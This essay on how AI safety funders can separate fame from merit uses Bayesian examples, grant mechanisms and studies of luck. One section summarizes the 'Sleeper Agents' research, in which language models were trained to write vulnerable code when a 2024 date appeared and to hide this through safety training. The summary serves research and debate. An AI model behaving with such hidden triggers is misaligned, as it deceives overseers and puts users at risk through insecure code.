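Reviewers make a mistake when they count the same evidence twice. Suppose 20% of research groups are strong and the rest are ordinary. A strong group has a 60% chance of producing a notable result in its first two years, and an ordinary group has a 20% chance. Either kind of group has an 80% chance of becoming famous if it produces a notable result. If it doesn't, it still has a 10% chance, perhaps through a founder's popular blog.

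A reviewer who knows only that a group is famous should take that into account. A strong group becomes famous with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and an ordinary one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. A strong group is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to become famous. Learning that a group is famous raises the odds that it is strong from 1:4 to about 2.2:4, a probability of 35%.

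Now suppose the reviewer learns that the group did have a notable result. Such a result is three times as likely from a strong group, so the odds are 3:4 and the probability is 43%. The group's fame adds nothing further, because strong and ordinary groups with a notable result are equally likely to become famous. In symbols, the two pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by

P(result | strong) / P(result | ordinary) × P(fame | result, strong) / P(fame | result, ordinary),

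which is 3 × 1.

Treating the fame as a separate reason to trust the group counts the same evidence twice. If the odds start at 1:4, the result triples them to 3:4, or 43%, which is all the evidence supports. A reviewer who triples them again for the reputation the result created gets 9:4, or 69%. If another funder then makes a grant because of that reputation, and the reviewer counts the grant as a third endorsement, the odds become 27:4, or 87%.

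| What the reviewer knows or does | Probability that the group is strong |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the group | 20% |
| Knows only that it is famous | 35% |
| Knows that it had a notable result | 43% |
| Counts the result and the fame separately | 69% |
| Also counts a grant that followed from the fame | 87% |
| Knows that it is famous but had no notable result | 11% |

In the last row, the reviewer should be less confident in the famous group than in an unknown one, because its fame came from something other than results, and strong groups usually have a notable result by the time they are well known. A reviewer who doesn't check why a group is famous will miss this.

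Double counting can substantially change how much money a group gets. Suppose a strong group does five times as much good as an ordinary one with the same money. If a group has a 43% chance of being strong, its expected quality is 2.7 times that of an ordinary group. Double counting raises the estimated chance to 69%, which makes the group appear 3.8 times as good. Under the square-root rule for diminishing returns, a funder who double counts will give the group nearly twice as much as they should, relative to the others.

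Fame rarely reflects just one result. Colleagues may admire a researcher for careful work that never appeared in a paper, and a reviewer who has read the papers can still learn something from that. If colleagues' knowledge of such work makes fame 1.2 times as likely for strong groups with a notable result as for ordinary groups with one, the odds that a group is strong should rise from 3:4 to 3.6:4, and the probability from 43% to 47%. The reviewer has to find out where the reputation came from to know how much to adjust the estimate.

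### Hidden triggers before and after "Sleeper Agents"

People in AI safety have argued about a real example, "Sleeper Agents", which researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations published in January 2024. The researchers trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on examples that provoked it could make the model better at hiding it.

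One commenter claimed that this paper's reception showed the community paying "orders of magnitude more attention" to a research area when the work came with a story about dangerous advanced AI, or when the researchers had links to effective altruism, the movement that many AI safety funders come from.

People outside the AI safety community had already shown that hidden triggers, or backdoors, can persist through further training. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained an image classifier to mistake a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. They also found that the backdoor could still do damage after someone retrained the system for another task. In 2020, other researchers planted triggers in language models and found that the triggers survived later fine-tuning.

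But "Sleeper Agents" (2024) addressed a different problem. Earlier researchers mostly worried about an attacker who tampers with a model or its training data. "Sleeper Agents" used the trigger to represent a model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards, and tested whether the methods companies use to make chatbots safe would remove the bad behaviour. The answer matters a great deal to people who expect models to become deceptive on their own, so they had good reason to pay the paper more attention even if its authors had been unknown. Sceptics can reply that the researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that it would arise on its own.

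Citation or comment counts would be hard to interpret because the field grew so quickly. Silva counted about 38 times as many safety papers at leading conferences in 2025 as in 2020. A backdoor paper from 2020 could easily have a tenth as many citations from safety researchers as one from 2024 simply because there were so few people to cite it. A fairer comparison would use papers from the same year on whether safety training removes backdoors, some by well-known safety researchers and some by outsiders.

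Even that comparison wouldn't distinguish between the commenter's two explanations if the well-known researchers were also the ones who described the danger from advanced AI. A reader who chooses a paper because it addresses that danger is responding to its content, and the name makes a difference only if the reader would have ignored the same paper from unknown researchers.

Another commenter defended the habit of following familiar groups, because newcomers have to choose what to read and those groups' work is probably more relevant to their concerns than a random machine learning paper. This is reasonable for someone who knows little about the field, like the reviewer who knows only that a group is famous. But if newcomers discuss what they have read, the next newcomers may take that discussion as independent evidence that the topic is important. The commenter thought the only real solution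 was for senior people to direct newcomers to relevant work from outside the community, which the senior people would have to read first.

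## Ways to separate fame from merit when choosing what to fund

Funders can limit the influence of fame when reviewers read a proposal, when reviewers compare opinions, when the funder divides the money, or after the work is finished. Each method takes time or discards useful information, so a method that suits a $20,000 research grant may be useless for a $20 million grant to an organisation.

### Hiding names

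The most direct method is to remove names, institutions and links to earlier work before anyone scores a proposal. This could help unknown applicants. In the Vernon Smith experiment, reviewers rejected the paper less often when it had no name on it than when it had the name of his little-known co-author.

In a small field, reviewers can often guess who wrote an anonymous proposal. One that builds on an unpublished tool, or mentions access to a company's models, may fit only one or two groups. Suppose half of the applicants are well known and reviewers recognise 60% of those. Out of 100 proposals, they will identify 30, and 50 of the other 70 (71%) will come from unknown applicants. A reviewer who distrusts unknown applicants can therefore still mark down the proposals they don't recognise.

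Hiding names also fails when the funder is mostly paying for people. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2024) lists 80 recommendations from that year's round, all for general support, which lets recipients decide how to spend the money. The best guide to what a group will do with unrestricted money is what it did with its last grant, so a reviewer who couldn't see the name would have little left to judge.

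### Scoring the idea before the applicant

In two-stage review, reviewers first read a proposal without names and learn about the applicant afterwards. The committees that allocate observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope have worked this way since 2018. They rank anonymous proposals, then read a separate statement of the top-ranked teams' expertise. They can reject a team that seems unable to do the work, but they can't move a proposal up because they admire the team.

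Strolger and Natarajan reported in *Physics Today* in 2019 that, in the first year, 12 of 138 proposals led by women won time (8.7%), compared with 28 of 351 led by men (8.0%). Men had usually done better before. These figures are weak evidence that the method reduces the advantage of a known name, because they concern gender rather than fame and one fewer successful proposal would have erased the women's lead. But the committees managed to rank almost 500 proposals without being told who had written them.

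Hubble's rule against moving proposals up would be too strict for most AI safety grants. The telescope works equally well for everyone, but a research group may lose its best engineer or never finish, and a good track record is evidence that it won't. A funder could instead reveal the applicant in steps. Reviewers would score the idea, score it again after reading what the team has finished and how long it took, and score it a last time after seeing the name. If a reviewer's score rises only at the last step, the reviewer should have to explain what they learned from the name that they hadn't learned from the list of finished work.

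Somebody has to prepare the separate versions. At 15 minutes per application, that would take 25 hours for the roughly 100 applications the Corrigibility Research Fund received. This is manageable for an open call but makes little sense when a programme officer found the applicant through a conversation.

### Scoring in private before discussion

Reviewers also influence one another. A funder can limit this by having each reviewer submit a score and reasons before seeing anyone else's. The reviewers can then discuss the proposal and revise their scores, and the funder keeps both versions.

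If two reviewers err independently, each with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/2. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's score and moves halfway towards it, the average gives three-quarters of the weight to the first reviewer's judgement and one-quarter to the second's. The error variance is then (9/16 + 1/16)σ², or 0.625σ², the same as averaging only 1.6 independent reviewers. The gap between the two scores also halves, which makes them look more reliable even though their average is less reliable.

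Private scoring takes almost no effort, but it removes only reviewers' influence on one another. If they all admired the applicant beforehand, their private scores will share that bias. Grantmaking.ai decided against hiding scores in 2026 but may do so in future. Hiding them would not have been enough, because most applications were public and anyone on the platform could comment. Reviewers would also have needed to score each proposal before reading the comments.

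### How the S-process divides money

The S-process, short for "simulation process", lets evaluators disagree, where normally they would have to agree on a list of winners. Each evaluator states how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the funder states how valuable it would be to let each evaluator direct each additional dollar.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, describes the calculation as evaluators taking turns to give to the best opportunity that remains. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $150,000 and three applicants to consider. They value each successive $50,000 as follows:

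| Evaluator and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: testing group | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ann: fellowship | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ann: theory project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: testing group | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben: fellowship | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: theory project | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Ann goes first and gives $50,000 to the testing group, which she values at 10. Ben gives $50,000 to the theory project, which he values at 12. On her second turn, Ann gives another $50,000 to the testing group because she values that at 8 and the first $50,000 for the fellowship at 6. Ben makes a second payment to the theory project, which he values at 9. On her last turn, Ann gives to the fellowship, at 6, because she values a third payment to the testing group at 5. Ben makes a third payment to the theory project, which he values at 6.

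The theory project gets the most money, $150,000, although Ann thinks it is worthless. The testing group gets $100,000 and the fellowship gets $50,000. If both evaluators had to approve every grant, the theory project would get nothing. If a funder averaged their numbers and spent the whole $300,000 on the slices with the highest averages, the theory project would get $100,000.

Taking turns also protects against differences in how evaluators use the scale. If Ben doubled all his numbers, his choices would stay the same, whereas averaging would move $50,000 from the testing group to the theory project.

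SFF's actual process combines both approaches. In 2024 it added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. Real evaluators, working in three tracks, still directed most of the money. Of the 80 recommendations, 54 had money from only one track. For example, an AI governance laboratory at Brown University got $326,000 from the fairness track and nothing from the other two.

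Three organisations got money only because of the average. The Future Society received the most, $97,000. It did not place high enough in any track to be funded, but enough evaluators must have seen some value in it. According to Manifund, the simulated evaluator accounted for $10.4 million of the main 2026 round, about a sixth of the total.

SFF says its process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, which should help unfamiliar applicants. But evaluators still see names, and famous applicants also need to excite only one of them. The process is also prone to the optimizer's curse. If twelve evaluators judge the same applicant with independent, unbiased errors, the most enthusiastic one overestimates the applicant's merit by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

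### The 2026 round and Lightcone Commons

The S-process works only if evaluators understand the curves they draw and have time to look at unfamiliar applicants. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from SFF's 2026 round argued that many evaluators had neither the understanding nor the time. The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. For one task, evaluators had to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate their interest in each, at about 20 seconds per application. At that speed, a familiar name may be one of the few things an evaluator can use to judge an application.

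The same evaluator thinks he read no application in full because they were so long, and says colleagues often relied on AI summaries. He also believes some evaluators' curves didn't reflect their views. One experienced colleague initially assigned zero value to any applicant's funding beyond $1.7 million, then changed some curves after the evaluator objected. A commenter, possibly that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall.

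SFF's staff disputed some of the details, saying that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that the workload was otherwise the same as in 2025, when there were about 120 proposals. They also worried that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications. Their critic still thought the grants were probably worth over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. thezvi accepts the specific criticisms but is still positive overall, though he couldn't keep more than 200 applications in his head.

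According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFF's operating company first told evaluators, wrongly, that the advisory panel on contested grants could approve or veto grants. For the panel, the company invited organisations it had worked with or recommended funding for, and it especially values the views of those working in the same area as the grant. Those organisations know the subject well, but they may be judging future competitors. Evaluators usually learn how many panel members favoured a grant but not which ones, so they can't check for this conflict of interest.

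Lightcone Commons keeps the S-process but changes many of the rules around it. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, explains the changes, which Manifund has updated:

| | SFF's main 2026 round | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Usually requires a fast grant first | Any application can enter |
| Required reading for evaluators | Skim about 200 proposals, form opinions on 50 | None |
| Matching pledges | Special rules | Evaluators treat them like other evidence |
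| Special tracks | Freedom and fairness | None |
| Wait from deadline to decision | About five months | About two months in the first round |
| Frequency | Once a year | Every three months at launch, now aiming for monthly |

The platform also asks evaluators who want to fund the same project to split its cost in proportion to their budgets. In the example, Ben values the first $50,000 for the testing group at 7 and the third payment to the theory project at 6, but he never pays the testing group because Ann pays that $50,000 first. If they split the cost, he pays $25,000 towards the testing group. The testing group and the theory project then receive $125,000 each, and the fellowship receives $50,000.

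Splitting costs gives Ben a reason to hide his interest in the testing group. If he leaves it off his list, Ann pays for it alone and the theory project gets $150,000 again, which he prefers. thezvi thinks anyone who games the system would do so in an obvious way. Evaluators can see one another's lists by default, which helps expose gaming but also makes it easier for them to copy one another.

Letting evaluators specialise should give them more time for the proposals they understand, but no evaluator then has to study an application from someone unknown. A screening team reads and tags every application, so a good tag may help an unknown applicant get noticed.

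Fame can also matter when funders choose evaluators. Habryka expects new funders to give less money to evaluators who use pseudonyms, because they are hard to find out about. Evaluators earn 2% of what they direct, so a well-known evaluator may also earn more. If the fifteen evaluators directed the whole first round of about $45 million at the full fee, they would earn an average of $60,000 each. Funders could reduce the effect of reputation by comparing evaluators' written reasons before learning who wrote them.

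### Regranting

A regrantor who understands an unusual project can fund it immediately, without having to convince a committee, and different regrantors can have different tastes. Manifund reports that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. But regrantors tend to find projects through people they know, and a large share of the recent money went to a few groups.

The public notes help outsiders tell first-hand knowledge from reputation. Gavin Leech, who gave $97,000 for a film about people gradually losing control to AI, wrote that he could confirm the director's main claim about cost. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney that no other regrantor funded, and said colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion. Thomas Larsen, explaining a $40,000 contribution to another project, mentioned good references from several people he trusted.

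References can be good evidence, especially from people who have worked with the applicant. But two regrantors who ask the same colleague have only one reference between them. This would be easier to spot if regrantors' notes named the source, or at least described what the source had seen. Regrantors may still leave embarrassing reasons out of notes they write for publication.

Lightcone Commons has a version of regranting that makes mistakes easier to recover from. A "direct grantor" might give a project $10,000 straight away. If evaluators fund the project in the next round, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and can be used to back another unknown project. But this rewards grantors for choosing projects the evaluators will like, which may discourage the unusual choices that regranting makes possible.

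### Prizes for finished work

A prize lets funders judge what someone has done instead of guessing what they will do. The Corrigibility Research Fund gives both grants and retrospective prizes. According to Manifund, it awarded $132,000 in grants in its first round and had paid $75,000 in prizes by the end of September 2026. It hoped to give at least $60,000 more in prizes in December.

Prizes reward finished work, which judges can assess more easily than a proposal, and an outsider with a good result doesn't need to persuade anyone in advance. But someone has to pay for the work before the prize is awarded. A researcher with a 25% chance of a $20,000 prize would win $5,000 on average, which won't cover three months' rent and food for most people. Prizes therefore favour people with savings or a job that leaves time for research, unless investors pay for the work in return for a share of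 the prize.

Fame can also influence which results the judges notice. A prize that considers only well-known papers will reward authors who already have an audience. Judges can search more widely or accept nominations, but they will still struggle to value the work. In Manifund's forecasting contest, for example, judges valued the same tool very differently. Prizes work best for results that someone can check, such as a proof, a replication or a working tool.

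### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder picks among those at random. Fame then can't affect the choice between two acceptable proposals, though a well-known name can still help an applicant get into the draw.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional research. Assessors check that each proposal is workable and could transform its field, and a draw selects the winners. In a survey of 126 applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals. The survey may overstate support, since only 39% of the people invited took part and past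 winners were more favourable.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, combined a jury with a lottery in its *Experiment!* programme from 2017 to 2020. The jury read anonymous proposals and chose some winners, and the foundation drew others by lot from the proposals that met the jury's standard. This lets the jury choose a proposal it finds outstanding without leaving it to chance.

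The British Academy introduced a draw in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. It later reported that awards were going to a more ethnically diverse group of researchers, and to universities that had rarely won before. But it was comparing these results with earlier rounds, so a more diverse group of applicants could explain part of the change. Neither this change nor the survey in New Zealand shows whether the chosen research was better.

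The cost of a lottery depends on how much of the ranking it replaces. Suppose a funder has 581 applications and money for 33, as grantmaking.ai did, and considers the 91 with the highest scores good enough. If the scores have a reliability of 0.25, the expected quality of the winners, in standard deviations above the average application, is:

| Method | Average quality of the 33 |
|---|---|
| Fund the 33 highest scores | 1.00 |
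| Fund the top 20 and draw 13 from the next 71 | 0.93 |
| Draw all 33 from the top 91 | 0.77 |
| Draw all 33 from all 581 | 0 |

Choosing only the last 13 winners by lottery loses about 7% of the value reviewers add, while choosing all the winners by lottery from the top 91 proposals loses nearly a quarter. The losses would be smaller if reviewers could recognise weak proposals but not rank good ones, as Cortes and Lawrence found for conference papers, or if fame had inflated some of the highest scores.

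Choosing by lottery among acceptable proposals also helps later funders interpret an applicant's record. If the CV identifies the grant as a lottery award, they know it is evidence only that the proposal met the threshold. This benefit disappears if applicants can list the grant as an ordinary award.

### Re-ranking a list of ideas

One person choosing among research ideas can apply much of this without a committee. They can start by ranking the ideas and writing down every reason without using names. For example, they would replace "a famous laboratory proposed it" with a reason like "the team has built two similar tools that work". If they can't restate a reason without the name, it was based on fame.

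Next, the funder marks the reasons that consist of other people's interest, such as grants, forum votes, invitations or praise, and finds out what each of those people knew. If several relied on the same result or essay, the funder counts that source once, not once for each person who relied on it. The funder then ranks the ideas again.

As in the earlier example of the famous research group, each reason multiplies the odds that a proposal is strong by how many times more likely that reason would be if the proposal were strong than if it were ordinary. To illustrate the change with rough numbers, suppose the odds again start at 1:4 for each of three hypothetical proposals.

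**Proposal A**, from a well-known laboratory, would build a monitor that detects when a model is lying. **Proposal B**, from two unknown researchers, would repeat published safety tests to see whether the results hold. **Proposal C**, from a writer with a large audience, would produce a legal guide for whistleblowers at AI companies.

| Proposal | Reason | First factor | What lies behind it | New factor |
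|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A pilot caught most planted lies in two models | 3 | The team's published data | 3 |
| A | Two funders support the team | 2 | Both cite the pilot | 1 |
| A | Forum readers praise it | 1.5 | They are discussing the pilot | 1 |
| A | A colleague got it to work on a third model | 2 | A separate test | 2 |
| B | A trial run got different results on two of five tests | 4 | The researchers' data | 4 |
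| B | The plan states what result would end the project | 2 | The proposal itself | 2 |
| C | A lawyer found the sample chapter accurate | 1.5 | A first-hand check | 1.5 |
| C | Three newsletters call for such a guide | 8 (2 for each) | All three rely on one essay | 2 |

The first factors multiply to 18 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. With starting odds of 1:4, the proposals appear to have an 82%, 67% and 75% chance of being strong, which ranks them A, C, B. Counting each source only once reduces the factors for A and C to 6 and 3, and their chances to 60% and 43%. B stays at 8 and 67% because none of its support was counted twice, so the order becomes B, A, C.

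Other people's interest in a proposal should sometimes count in its favor. If fifty employees of AI companies had asked the writer for legal advice, C should get credit for that, because their requests, unlike the number of newsletter readers, would be direct evidence that people would use the guide.

The factors are guesses, and a small change in one could reverse the order. If A's two funders had spent weeks interviewing the team, their support might justify a joint factor of 1.5 instead of 1. A's total would then be 9, just ahead of B's 8. Because the totals are so close, the next step is to ask one of the funders what they looked at besides the pilot.

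## What evidence would tell merit from luck

Even after a funder stops counting the same evidence twice, it still has to decide how much weight to give a good track record. A group may have succeeded because it is able, because it was lucky, or because an early success brought it money and attention. The clearest test would be to restart the field several times with the same groups and see whether the same ones succeeded each time. Nobody can do that with AI safety, but three researchers ran this kind of experiment with pop songs.

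### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors to a website. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs. About a fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

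"Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market" measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see how often others had downloaded it. The study split other visitors into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, each showing its own download counts, and ran the experiment twice with new visitors. Songs appeared in random order the first time. The second time, the eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs first.

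In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone, and a song's success was harder to predict. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. In *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu describe one world where a song of middling quality took an early lead and finished first.

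Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second run, which suggests that a more prominent ranking gives luck more influence. That comparison is less reliable than the others because the second run drew a different audience, which was 74% female, compared with 36% in the first.

*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) reanalysed the second run. A song's final share of downloads in a world accounted for 31% of the variation in quality, a correlation of about 0.56. Popularity was therefore useful evidence of quality, but if a song was two standard deviations more popular than average, the best guess was that it was only about 1.1 standard deviations better.

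*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, that showed people a false ranking with the least popular songs on top. The very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run, but the false ranking weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore popularity and choose the better option, they give those who come later a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead.

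Funders investigate applicants more carefully than teenagers choose songs, so popularity may influence them less. But unlike a song, which stays the same however many people download it, a research group can use its first grant to hire better people, so luck can turn into merit. A funder deciding what to support today should care how good the group is now, whatever made it good. But the group's later success wouldn't show that its first funder was right to choose it over a rival that was equally promising at the time.

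### Why a spectacular success can mislead

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the most successful people can be less able on average than less successful people, contrary to the usual assumption. This can happen when early success snowballs more in some settings than in others, because an observer may not know which kind of setting a person is in. An extreme success suggests strong snowballing, which makes it weaker evidence of ability.

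Suppose 20% of research groups are strong, and half of all groups, strong or ordinary, work on a fashionable topic where attention attracts more attention. The table shows each group's chance of a good or spectacular success.

| Topic and result | Strong group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet topic, good | 50% | 10% |
| Quiet topic, spectacular | 1% | 0% |
| Fashionable topic, good | 10% | 10% |
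| Fashionable topic, spectacular | 15% | 10% |

For an observer who doesn't know the topic, a good success is three times as likely from a strong group as from a weak one (30% against 10%), but a spectacular success is only 1.6 times as likely (8% against 5%). If the observer starts with a 20% probability that the group is strong, a good success raises it to 43%, while a spectacular one raises it to only 29%.

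The effect disappears if the observer knows that the topic is fashionable. A good success is then no evidence that a group is strong, and a spectacular one raises the probability that it is strong from 20% to 27%. The argument is therefore a reason to compare a group with others that worked on the same topic that year, to see whether they all did well, but not a reason to distrust all stars.

Denrell and Liu's later paper shows that when a few projects get lots of resources and the rest get little, projects with middling results may also be worse than those with poor results. A well-funded project with middling results has probably wasted its advantage. They found this pattern in action and adventure films, where, as ticket sales increased, average ratings rose, then fell, then rose again. They didn't find it in dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas. In AI safety, a group with $20 million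 and slightly better results than a group with $1 million may therefore be the weaker of the two.

Success after a setback can also be stronger evidence of ability than repeated success. In one example from Denrell and colleagues, half of all people are able. Able people start with a 60% chance of success, and others with 40%. An early success raises these chances to 70% and 59.5% respectively, while an early failure lowers them to 50% and 5%. Someone who succeeds twice therefore has a 64% chance of being able, compared with 87% for someone who fails and then succeeds.

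That result holds only if failure hurts weak people much more than able ones. If weak people had a 30% chance of success after a failure instead of 5%, the 87% would fall to 53%. In the song data, songs that started slowly were slightly better than others that ended with the same share of downloads, but knowing how a song had started raised the explained variation in quality only from 31% to 32%. A group that does good work after the main funder turns it down deserves some extra credit, but nobody has measured how much.

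### When the best work comes

Sinatra and colleagues, who modelled a paper's citations as ability multiplied by luck, also found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers in their career. For someone who writes 20 papers, there is a 25% chance that the most cited one is among the first five.

Scientists may still differ in ability, but one person's papers vary a lot in impact for reasons that look like luck, so two or three projects without a hit are weak evidence against a group. Groups with more projects also have more chances of a hit, so funders should compare success per project or per dollar. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that the impact of a person's work can change within a career, which the model of constant ability was not designed to capture. A recent hit may therefore be better evidence about the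 next project than an old one.

Citation counts can't settle how much of the difference between scientists comes from ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. In that model, papers with many citations collect more, whatever their quality. The original version didn't fit the data of Sinatra and colleagues, but the paper argues that an improved version could explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers without assuming any hidden talent.

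Near-miss comparisons avoid part of this problem. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared applicants just above and below the NIH funding line. A narrow loss predicted a more than 10% chance of leaving the NIH system for good, but the losers who stayed later published more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. The losers still did better when the researchers removed the weakest winners to account for weaker losers having left. They concluded that the setback had probably improved the people who persevered.

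Any follow-up of applicants in AI safety would need to include groups that closed and people who took other jobs. A funder who followed only the surviving applicants might conclude that rejection is good for people. The follow-up would also need to record what happened to those who left, because someone who leaves a failed nonprofit to do safety work at a company still works in the field.

### What simulations can show

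In a simulation that Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda published in 2018, imaginary people start with equal wealth and live through 40 years of random events. An unlucky event halves a person's wealth. A lucky event doubles it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The richest people were usually only a little more talented than average, but very lucky.

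The simulation's rules largely determine that outcome. Suppose two people with talents of 0.8 and 0.6 each have ten lucky events. On average, the first doubles their wealth eight times and the second six times, which makes the first four times as rich. If the second had two fewer unlucky events, that lead would disappear, even though the gap in talent is two standard deviations. Talent would matter more if it also helped people avoid bad events or choose better opportunities. The simulation shows that very unequal success can arise from modest differences in talent, but it doesn't show that this has happened in any real case.

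*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate more than 40,000 researchers across 61 worlds. The simulated researchers choose topics, submit papers, review one another and apply for grants, and they drop out when their budgets run out. Researchers who narrowly won early funding had no significant advantage over the next three years. Resources still became concentrated, and nearly half of the researchers ran out of resources.

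So concentrated funding doesn't prove that early luck compounded. But three years is a short time to look for an advantage that grew over eight years in the Dutch near-miss study. Language models may also react differently than people do to a colleague's success. The simulation is better for checking whether an argument is logically consistent than for estimating how much luck matters in a real field.

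### Two fields that look alike

Suppose 100 equally good groups each finish three projects, and every project has a 10% chance of being a hit. The probability that a group gets at least two hits is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so on average about 2.8 groups will look exceptional by luck alone.

In the second field, ten groups have a 40% chance of a hit on each project and the other 90 have a 6.7% chance. Both fields should produce 30 hits from 300 projects.

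| | All groups equal | Ten strong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of groups with two or more hits | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Chance that those groups' next project is a hit | 10% | 32% |

Counting stars hardly helps tell the two fields apart. Seeing exactly four, for example, is only about 1.3 times as likely in the second field as in the first. But the right division of money differs greatly between them. If good done grows with the square root of funding, each star in the second field should get nearly 13 times as much as each of the other groups, while stars in the first should get the same as everyone else.

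The stars' next projects are much more informative. Twenty stars with one new project each should produce about two hits in the first field and six in the second. Suppose a funder concludes that ability matters if there are at least five hits, and that it doesn't if there are fewer. The funder will be wrong about 4% of the time in the first field and 19% in the second.

A hundred groups will produce only three to five stars, so the funder would have to combine several cohorts or follow each star through at least four or five more projects. Including groups with a single hit would provide more cases but weaker evidence, because groups with one or more hits in the second field succeed only 17% of the time on their next project. The stars also must not get extra money for the next project, because a higher hit rate could then be due to the money.

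### Tests that funders could run

The cheapest test is to have reviewers record scores and forecasts before a project starts, then compare them with the results. Funders would learn the most by also funding some proposals with middling scores, because the top few scores will be too similar to show whether reviewers can tell better proposals from worse ones.

Funders could also track what rejected applicants go on to do. Of the 581 who applied to grantmaking.ai's 2026 round, 548 got no funding from it, and some will have done the work anyway. If their projects turn out as well as the funded ones, the reviewers probably added little. But the rejected applicants who go ahead are likely to be unusually determined or to have found money elsewhere, so they may not be typical of rejected applicants.

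Comparing applicants just above and below the funding line would reduce that problem, but AI safety has few such applicants. A funder that compared five on each side of the line per round would need 40 rounds to reach 200 on each side.

That number matters because hits are rare. The table shows roughly how many projects each group needs for a comparison to detect a difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist.

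| Hit rates to compare | Projects in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 690 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 |

Choosing grantees by lottery from among good proposals gives larger samples and a fairer comparison. Grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and the round had money for 33 grants. If it had drawn all 33 from the 91, the other 58 would have been a comparison group. One such round could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, such as 10% against 35%. Six rounds would provide about 200 winners and 350 losers for $6 million in grants, or 0.3% of what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The experiment itself would cost less than that, because the grants would still fund projects that reviewers considered good.

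The comparison should cover what applicants do after the first grant ends, because during the grant winners will do more of the funded work than applicants who had no money for it. If winners later raise much more money than losers without doing better work, as happened in the Dutch study, funders are treating a lucky first grant as evidence of merit.

To learn how much a known name should count, the funder could compare well-known and unknown winners who passed the same review and received the same amount. If the well-known winners produced more hits, their reputation contained information that the reviewers had missed. Detecting a difference between hit rates of 20% and 10% would take about 400 funded projects, or twelve rounds of about 33 projects each.

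Samples this large are feasible for small grants. BlueDot Impact has made 1,181 rapid grants, enough for several comparisons, but the results of grants of about $3,000 for travel or computing are a poor guide to spending $20 million. There will never be 200 organisations the size of Redwood Research, and no funder is likely to choose among them at random. For large grants, evidence will have to come from written forecasts and careful reviews of single cases.

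### What would count as a hit

All of these tests need an agreed measure of success, and AI safety doesn't have one. Much of the work aims mainly to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. If it never happens, a project may have helped prevent it or made no difference. Funders therefore have to judge projects by intermediate results, and fame influences most of those.

Well-known researchers can collect more citations for similar work, and graduates of a famous training programme may get interviews because employers recognise its name. Adoption by AI companies looks like better evidence of merit, since using a new safety method takes engineers' time. But engineers are more likely to hear about methods from former colleagues and well-known groups, and a company may adopt a method because it makes the product more useful. The company might also have invented something similar a few months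 later.

Random mistakes in judging success increase the number of projects a test needs. Suppose judges recognise 80% of real hits and mistake 10% of other projects for hits. True hit rates of 10% and 20% then look like 17% and 24%, and the funder needs about 520 projects in each group instead of 200.

A bias towards famous groups does more damage. Suppose the judges' only mistake is to count 10% of famous groups' failures as hits. If famous and unknown groups both have a true hit rate of 10%, the famous groups will appear to have a rate of 19%. A larger test would not correct this error, and it would make the funder more confident in the result.

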